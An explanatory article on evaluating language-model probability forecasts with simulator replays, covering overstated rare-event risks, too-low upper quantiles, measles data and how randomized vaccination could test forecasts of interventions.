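Replays are especially useful for rare events, which real data seldom contain. In the city simulator, Lee and colleagues asked 940 questions about events that happened in at least one replay but in no more than 5% of them, such as a nuclear meltdown or a second flood. The events had an average probability of 0.015, but all 24 language models overstated the risk, with average forecasts ranging from 0.05 to 0.30. None did better than a constant forecast of 0.05.

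The excess Brier score barely separates forecasts of small probabilities, so the researchers used the excess logarithmic score, measured in bits:

$$q\log_2\frac{q}{f} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-f}.$$

If the true probability is 0.015, a forecast of 0.05 has an excess of 0.025 bits and a forecast of 0.30 has an excess of 0.42 bits.

Lee and colleagues selected these questions by their probability instead of by what happened, which avoids the usual form of the forecaster's dilemma. But some of the overstatement could still come from the selection. For example, two cities could have identical reports but a hidden difference that makes the chance of a meltdown 0.02 in one and 0.18 in the other. A forecaster who sees only the reports should answer 0.10 for both. If we keep only the question with a probability below 0.05, this sensible forecast looks five times too high. Always answering 0.05 also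 has an unfair advantage, because that number is the cutoff used to choose the questions. A fairer baseline is the average frequency of the same event in other cities, and 16 of the 24 language models did better than that.

When Lee and colleagues asked for quantiles in the strategy game, the forecasts erred in the opposite direction. Outcomes should exceed a correct 75th percentile only 25% of the time, but for forecasts 150 turns ahead they exceeded it 55.8% of the time on average. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real data on measles in US states from 1928 to 1962, where outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile 82.3% of the time for forecasts 20 weeks ahead.

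The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of question. Most quantities in the strategy game grew strongly after the snapshot, and forecasts that underestimate ordinary growth will have upper quantiles that are too low. The language models may have expected too little growth, too little variation or both. A language model could therefore give a health department an exaggerated probability of a rare disaster and also a worst-case bound that is too low. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether both errors occur for the same outcome, so it would be worth asking for both the probability and the bound and checking that they agree.

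### From simulated worlds to real interventions

The replays start from the complete state of the simulated world, but the forecasters see only a report. In the epidemic model, the complete state includes which people are infected, who their contacts are, and when the infected will recover. The report gives only totals, so even a forecaster who used it perfectly would be less certain of the outcome than someone who knew the complete state, and would have an excess score above zero.

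Missing information does not explain all of the error, though. For the epidemics without a vaccine, Lee and colleagues also made a forecast from standard epidemic equations, using only the numbers in the report. That forecast was a single value with no uncertainty, yet it did better than 17 of the 24 language models.

It is less clear how well the results carry over to real interventions. The simulated people don't change their behaviour as cases rise, coverage differs from what the report announced only by chance, and the vaccine works as stated. A real forecaster has to predict all three. The language models' combined ranking across the three simulators closely matched their ranking on two leaderboards for real-world forecasting, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.86, but not on a third, where the correlation was 0.37. For the vaccination test alone, the correlation with that third leaderboard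 was 0.45, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.88. The measles data show that one mistake occurs in both simulated and real forecasts, but they don't test forecasts of an intervention.

We also can't use replays to check whether the simulator is right. If a health department's epidemic model misrepresents how people mix, a forecaster who matches the model's replays exactly will get a perfect excess score but still mislead the department.

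### Which of the four statistics can real outcomes test?

When places use an intervention under the conditions a forecast assumed, their outcomes can test the forecast's expected count, worst-case bound and threshold probability. This takes many outbreaks, and a bound far into the tail may be untestable in practice. For example, 100 outbreaks have a 99% chance of all staying below a bound if the true chance of exceeding it is 1 in 10,000 per outbreak, and still a 90% chance if it is 1 in 1,000.

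An evaluator can test the same three statistics only indirectly for the option that a place did not use. The evaluator can look at places that did use it, but must account for other ways in which those places differ. Random assignment makes this much easier. If a government decides at random which towns vaccinate early, the towns that vaccinate late show the range of outcomes that the early ones would otherwise have had. The evaluator can then test the forecasts for both options, provided that the towns are separate enough that vaccination in one does not affect the epidemic in another.

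The probability of no improvement can be tested only when it compares separate epidemics, as Boudreau and colleagues' formula does. With random assignment, an evaluator could compare every early town with every late one and count how often the early town had at least as many cases. The probability that vaccination failed to improve a town's own epidemic depends on the coupling, which cannot be observed. The data could refute a forecast of that probability only if it lay outside the bounds set by the two groups' distributions.
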